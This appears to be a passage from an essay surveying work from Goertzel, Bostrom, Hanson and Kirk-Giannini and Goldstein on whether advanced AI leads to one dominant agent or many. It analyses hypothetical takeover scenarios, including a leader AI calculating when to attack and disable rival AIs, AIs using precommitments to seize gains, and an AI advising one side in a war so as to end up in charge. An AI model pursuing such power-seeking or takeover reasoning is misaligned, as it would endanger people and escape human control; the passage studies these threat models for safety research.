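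According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon raised a different objection, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a Friendly AI. Goertzel had a partial answer, which was that the Nanny would not rapidly improve itself, so its builders would not have to keep its goals stable through a vast increase in intelligence. But they would still have to give it the right goals. The Nanny would need a good model of what people would want if they knew more, in order to predict which actions a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Such a model is close to part of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Goertzel considered extremely speculative.

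Goertzel conceded that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals precisely. The Nanny would be instructed to consider that it might be misinterpreting them, but he acknowledged that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might find a fatal flaw just after switching it on.

### Why both came back to central control

Hutter and Goertzel each allowed for many AIs, but each also saw a task that might need a central power. Hutter considered how to keep the peace among minds that selection had made competitive. Their collaboration would last only if violators could not profit, and perhaps only a world government could ensure that. Goertzel's concern was stopping anyone, human or AI, from building something too dangerous. The society he described with Pitt could correct an ordinary deviant but not one that suddenly outgrew the rest, while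 the Nanny would try to prevent such a system from existing.

The two authorities would serve different interests. Hutter's government would come from the virtual society after people had lost control, and it could keep perfect order among AIs without protecting any humans. People would build Goertzel's Nanny and choose its goals before they lost control. That would give them a better chance of surviving, but only if they acted early and agreed on who would build it.

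Goertzel accepted that the Nanny would "sort of" need a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they ever had, or one party would have to install the Nanny without asking the rest. In their 2012 article, Goertzel and Pitt doubted that all countries would agree to ban the research, for much the same reason that Chalmers's West Point cadets gave, and thought it would be nearly impossible to monitor who was doing it. A working Nanny might solve the monitoring problem, but governments could not use it to enforce a ban before it was built.

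If one party installed the Nanny alone, other governments would have to trust that its builders had not secretly programmed it to obey them. Goertzel thought the builders had a good reason not to do this, because anybody who suspected they had a secret password might capture and torture them for it. He preferred an open, international and democratic project, which would make such secret control less likely. But such a project would also show every other team how to build an equally intelligent AI without the restrictions.

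## 2013 to 2026: how later work took up the question

Hutter described a society of AIs and Goertzel a single guardian, but neither worked out how to tell which was more likely. Bostrom began to address this in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage noted in a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), that the subject had until then appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Bostrom devoted one chapter to whether a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and another to "multipolar" outcomes, in which no single agent takes over the world. He called a future shaped by one superintelligent agent "unipolar".

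### Takeoff speed and the number of winners

Bostrom compared how long a takeoff, the climb from human-level to strongly superhuman intelligence, would last with how far apart the competing projects would be. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one begins its own. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at once, and none may ever get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A takeoff of some months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

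Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build, to find out how far the second country typically lagged behind the first. The lag was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, and 60 for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. For satellites, crewed spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, it was only one to four months. Bostrom judged these gaps to be longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

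Six Cold War races are not much evidence about software, which needs no uranium or launch pads. But Bostrom also gave an example from mathematics, where an idea that fits on a few sheets of paper stayed secret for years. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978.

Even if several projects take off at once, there may be only one winner. Bostrom modelled the growth of an AI's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At what he called the crossover, the AI begins to supply more than everyone else working on it. If a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, a project six months behind the leader will still be three months short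 of its own crossover when the leader finishes.

He also worked out a case with numbers. Let I be the AI's intelligence and c the constant effort that people supply, which is enough to double I every 18 months. If improvement gets easier in proportion to I, then after the crossover dI/dt = (c + I)I. Intelligence doubles in the next 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18, so the equation must fail some time before that. Applying it to two projects that are three months apart gives the following:

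| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's intelligence, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 4.2 |
| 17.9 | 33 |

The two projects would be 12 percent apart at the crossover, which an observer might reasonably call a close race. The race would still look fairly close a year later.

This result depends on improvement getting easier as the AI gets better. If the difficulty stays constant and each AI does all the work on itself, both grow exponentially, and the leader's relative advantage never changes. Bostrom offered the numbers only as an illustration, and there are reasons to doubt that AI progress would follow this pattern. Brundage reported that Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that more effort, measured by funding, makes a technology improve faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that rising complexity might one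 day stall AI research.

The table also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, whereas Hanson had stressed in 2008 how widely information leaks. Bostrom agreed that copying helps those behind, but a project that is far enough behind may be unable to use what the leader has found. He added that an AI's parts need not have wishes of their own, so rivals would find no disgruntled employees to bribe. That is a good point about an AI that can run its own research, but until then the laboratory will be staffed by people, who can take what they know to a rival.

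### How many AIs might become one

Bostrom did not think a multipolar outcome would be safe for people. Like Hanson, he compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people own capital and can vote for taxes on it, but machines might earn higher returns than people. Suppose people start with 99 percent of all wealth and double it every year, while AIs start with 1 percent and triple it. After 20 years, people are about a million times richer but own less than 3 percent of all wealth. The owners of the other 97 percent would largely decide whether people kept their share.

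*Superintelligence 17*, written by the organisers of an online reading group on the book, pointed out that forecasting such a world requires knowing how the agents would interact as well as what each one wants. It also warned against inferring from the little space Bostrom gave to multipolar outcomes that most people in the field thought a singleton more likely.

Bostrom suggested several ways in which a world of many AIs could later become a singleton, including a second technological leap. Two projects might complete the first takeoff a few days apart, too close for either to dominate. Research would then move thousands of times faster than it did when people were doing it. The leader might make another big breakthrough, such as a much better kind of AI, within hours, which would make its lead of a few days decisive. Bostrom added that this advantage would disappear if technology also spread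 thousands of times faster.

He thought an emulation economy was especially open to this. Emulations might be the first wave of superintelligence and then invent a self-improving AI. In that case, Hanson would be right about the first transition and Yudkowsky about the next one.

A treaty is another route, and Bostrom was more careful than I. J. Good had been about why rivals might fail to agree. Each side has to check that the other is complying. Reliable lie detectors would help, but a leader could order subordinates to cheat and hide it from everyone, then have the memory of the order erased, so that an honest answer to inspectors would be worthless. States could agree to test their officials regularly for any intention to do this, but the testing has to begin before anyone has a chance to cheat.

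The parties also have to divide the gains. Some AIs might be able to bind themselves in advance and prove it. If one of them publicly commits to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99 percent of the benefit, the others must accept 1 percent or get nothing. They could protect themselves by committing beforehand to refuse unfair offers, so whichever AI commits first has the advantage, even if it is no more intelligent than the others. If two AIs make incompatible commitments, the result might be war.

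Bostrom thought that if the AIs reached an agreement at all, they would probably do so quickly, and a singleton could then arise almost at once. He also thought that something like Shulman's superorganisms might lead to one. Large organisations of people lose much of the benefit of their size to internal politics, but organisations of AIs with a shared goal might not, and could grow until very few organisations were left.

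### Hanson's thousand clans

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a book-length account of the competitive emulation economy he had outlined in 2008. He assumed there would be few regulations and used standard economics and social science to fill in the details.

Hanson now called all the copies of one original human a clan, and expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In his scenario, clan members trust one another more than people today trust their families or identical twins. They borrow money, bargain over wages and take part in politics as a clan. Most emulations are short-lived copies that end after one task.

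These clans resemble Shulman's superorganisms much more than the copies in Hanson's earlier work did. In 1994 Hanson thought some families of copies might fight constantly, but in the book clans keep their members from arguing or competing, to stay united. He still did not expect one clan to absorb the rest. Different clans supply workers to the same firms, and shifting coalitions of clans dominate the politics of firms and cities.

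Some of Hanson's other predictions point toward fewer centres of power. Most emulations live in a few big city-states, because they can meet in virtual reality without traffic jams. A strong central ruler is more practical than today, since a ruler can run faster than everyone else and put loyal copies of itself in sensitive posts. He expected fewer small wars but more big ones. His world could have an enormous number of minds, about a thousand important clans and only a handful of governments. Whether it counts as "many" depends on whether you count minds, clans or governments, and the number of governments probably matters most for the danger of war or of a singleton.

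The book's scenario needs emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities, which now looks very unlikely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, reports that the best language models were already outscoring experts with doctorates on difficult science questions by March 2025. Nobody had emulated a human brain by then. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson had also said that AI was at least a century away and that the boom then under way did not look different from earlier ones. Yudkowsky's 2008 guess about which technology would come first has held up much better.

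### Comic-book villains and conquistadors

Hanson restated his case against a local takeoff, which does not depend on emulations, in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). In the scenario he rejected, a small team has a secret design that within days or months makes its AI better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. Hanson compared this to a comic-book plot about a super-villain.

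Hanson gave fifteen reasons for thinking it unlikely, most of them in less than a line. He argued, for example, that the overall design of a system had made only a modest difference to how well it worked in sixty years of AI research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress did not come from a few geniuses. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that Hanson's sources often supported weaker claims than his own, and Muehlhauser "definitely" agreed.

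One of the fifteen bears on Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Hanson argued that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have needed only a small change in the brain. If so, humans won as a population by pooling what they learned, and no individual mind had to be very far ahead. But on this explanation humans still crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, and the chimpanzees lost out. A large group of AIs that could share discoveries only with one another might cross a similar threshold.

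In 2014 Hanson also responded to Bostrom's book. He imagined somebody in the year 1000 who had heard that a powerful thing called industry was coming and would involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square to make everyone bow down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected the same of superintelligence, because being good at many mental tasks takes many good mental tools. He conceded that a sudden gain was plausible for emulations, since an emulation that almost works is not very useful. This is awkward for him, because his own preferred technology might then begin with one owner far ahead.

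*Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Grace, included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a firm that grew so rich would be more likely to have its property confiscated than to rob everyone else. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. In his example, if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

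Others in the discussion doubted that a conqueror has to outproduce everyone. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics replied that the Spaniards had many local allies and carried diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI might have allies too. It could advise one side in a world war and end up in charge afterward.

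This is a fair answer to Hanson's requirement that one project be more capable than everybody else combined, because divided people would not combine their capabilities. But it also gives the other AIs a larger role, since they could warn people about what the first AI was doing or advise the other side.

The same dispute also arises over slower takeoffs. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo granted that the Industrial Revolution had given great power to a few nations rather than one, and that the leading nations had kept each other in check. Those nations industrialised over decades, so they had plenty of time to buy a neighbour's machines and hire its engineers.

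### Attack, defence and lag

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, is the most explicit attempt to say when a single AI will dominate. They consider AIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. The first such AI has reason to disable any other that could interfere with its plans, and the second has reason to prepare a defence.

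Their simplest model has four lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time:** how long an AI takes to be free to pursue its goals and able to attack or defend, which is assumed to be the same for both AIs.
- **Lag time:** how long after the first AI the second one starts.
- **Attack time:** how long the first AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time:** how long the second AI needs to protect itself.

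The first AI attacks after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out. The outcome is therefore unipolar if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

In Yudkowsky's race between AI-1 and AI-2, AI-1 is six hours ahead. If AI-2 needs two hours to protect itself, AI-1 wins as long as its attack takes less than eight hours. The follower has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by at least the length of the leader's head start.

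Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave an example in which somebody expects the lag to be months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. With the probabilities they assigned, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. In another example, with an average lag of 15, an average attack time of 30 and an average defence time of 3, the chance is about 0.3 percent. They chose these inputs to show how the model works, so neither result is a forecast.

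They tentatively argued that attacks are likely to be quicker than defences. If attacker and defender each look for one flaw in a computer system, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. Defence gets easier when the defender has the resources to find nearly all the flaws. More AI projects would shorten the lag between attack and defence, while large, unpredictable jumps in capability would lengthen it.

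Bostrom had argued that a takeoff which speeds up toward the end widens the gap between projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagreed, because in their model only the time when each AI is ready matters, though they acknowledged that the shape of the takeoff could matter if stronger AIs were more likely to win. Their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but AI speed still affects the result, because faster AIs shorten the attack and the defence but not the lag, which human researchers have already fixed. If the times in the second example are in days, the attack takes 30 days and the defender is ready after 18, made up of a 15-day lag and 3 days of defence, so both AIs survive. If both AIs think and act ten times as fast, the attack takes 3 days and the defence 0.3, but the lag is still 15 days. The defender is then ready after 15.3 days, more than twelve days too late.

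The model then lets each AI choose whether to attack. The leader will usually attack unless failure would be very bad for it. Suppose it has a 92 percent chance of victory, values victory at 100 and values leaving the other AI alone at 50. It should attack unless it values failure below −525, so only a very harsh punishment would deter it.

An AI is more cautious when it does not know whether it is in the lead. If it is behind, a rival may destroy it while it prepares to attack. Having more rivals also makes it more cautious, since it must defeat all of them. An AI with a 92 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals has only a 43 percent chance of defeating all ten, if the attacks succeed or fail independently. They might not be independent, because ten AIs with the same security flaw would all fall to the same attack.

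### Would people be safer with many?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively preferred a multipolar outcome. They imagined that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI became dominant, there would be a 10 percent chance that it was on humanity's side. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and there would almost certainly be at least some. People might then survive as part of a coalition, as small states do.

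This argument is strongest when people are bad at making AIs safe. If they succeed only 10 percent of the time, a world of many AIs is the better choice if it gives people more than a 10 percent chance of survival. If they succeed 90 percent of the time, a world of many AIs would have to give people more than a 90 percent chance, and the friendly majority would still have to prevent or win any war with the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognised that people could be civilian casualties in a long conflict between AIs, and that this could reverse their conclusion.

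An AI can also do terrible harm without being able to take over. Sotala later suggested considering a "major strategic advantage", enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, and there would be no singleton. Rivals that can prevent such an AI from taking over may still be unable to stop it killing people, which is the danger in Yudkowsky's unanimous case.

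The draft assumes that AIs do not bargain. If the follower gives up something in return for peace, the leader can take it and attack anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allowed that large gains from trade might persuade a leader to keep its word, which would make several survivors more likely. A court that could enforce the agreement would also give the leader a reason to keep it, so Hanson's 2012 contract remedy is relevant here, as is Goldstein's later proposal, with Salib, to give AIs legal rights. But the court must be strong enough to punish the leader, and a leader that can disable every other AI can probably disable the court as well. Contracts would therefore have to be in force before any AI was that far ahead.

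They acknowledged that although having more AI projects makes a multipolar outcome more likely, it also makes it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous AIs, or to find and disable the ones that others build.

### Copies by the million

By the middle of the 2020s, people could measure some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compiled estimates of how fast AI was improving. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms had the effect of another threefold increase, and improvements made after training added roughly another threefold. Together these amount to about a fortyfold increase a year. Growth in computing power accounts for about two fifths of that on a logarithmic scale.

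This record fits Hanson's view fairly well. The growth did not come from a single insight, and much of it came from buying more chips, which several companies could do. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, had predicted a feedback loop of this kind and described it again in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He expected that once AI worked, money and talent would pour in and speed up progress further, as happened with aviation after the Wright brothers showed that their aeroplane could fly. Feedback of this kind helps a whole industry. But better methods account for more than half of the increase in these estimates, and a company can keep its methods secret more easily than it can hide a data centre.

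The computing power available for running models was also rising about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies each year, while human research effort was growing by less than 5 percent a year. If AIs came to do as much research as people and the trends continued, they would be doing 25 times as much a year later. An AI workforce equal to 100,000 researchers would grow to the equivalent of 2.5 million after one year and more than 60 million after two.

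Those millions would be copies of a few models, running in data centres owned by a few companies. They would resemble Hanson's clans in number, though their loyalty to one another would depend on their training. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a company six months behind could run about a third as many copies on the same hardware, and it could make up the difference by owning about 3.2 times as many chips. As long as that is possible, a rich competitor can overcome a lead in methods, and chip makers and investors help to keep the race close.

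### Why a close race may not stay close

Several companies are competing to build the most capable AI in 2026, and none has gained a lasting lead. Hanson's view that innovation spreads has therefore held up reasonably well for the years in which people have directed the research and moved between employers. His objection to the scenario of a lone genius in a secret laboratory also looks sound, since large companies with many suppliers run the leading projects.

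Yudkowsky's threshold concerns what happens when AIs do most of the work of improving AI. His theory would also predict a close race before that point, because k stays below one until some project passes the threshold. In the calculation from Bostrom's model, the two projects were within 12 percent of each other at the crossover, and less than 18 months later one was 33 times as capable as the other. If improvement gets harder instead, the same two projects could stay close indefinitely. The present gap between companies is consistent with both possibilities.

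Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality is another reason for caution. A two-month lag matters little unless an AI could do something decisive in that time, such as disabling its rivals in a week. Even if several companies reach superintelligence at the same time, Bostrom's second leap could still put one ahead of the others.

Governments and companies can influence whether one AI dominates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends acting early to prevent power from becoming concentrated, for instance by spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These measures would shorten the lag between competitors and give the followers more means to defend themselves, but they would also give more parties access to dangerous abilities.

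When research speeds up, a developer that trails the leader by the same number of months is further behind in capability. Changes in that lag as research accelerates may therefore be the most useful thing to watch.
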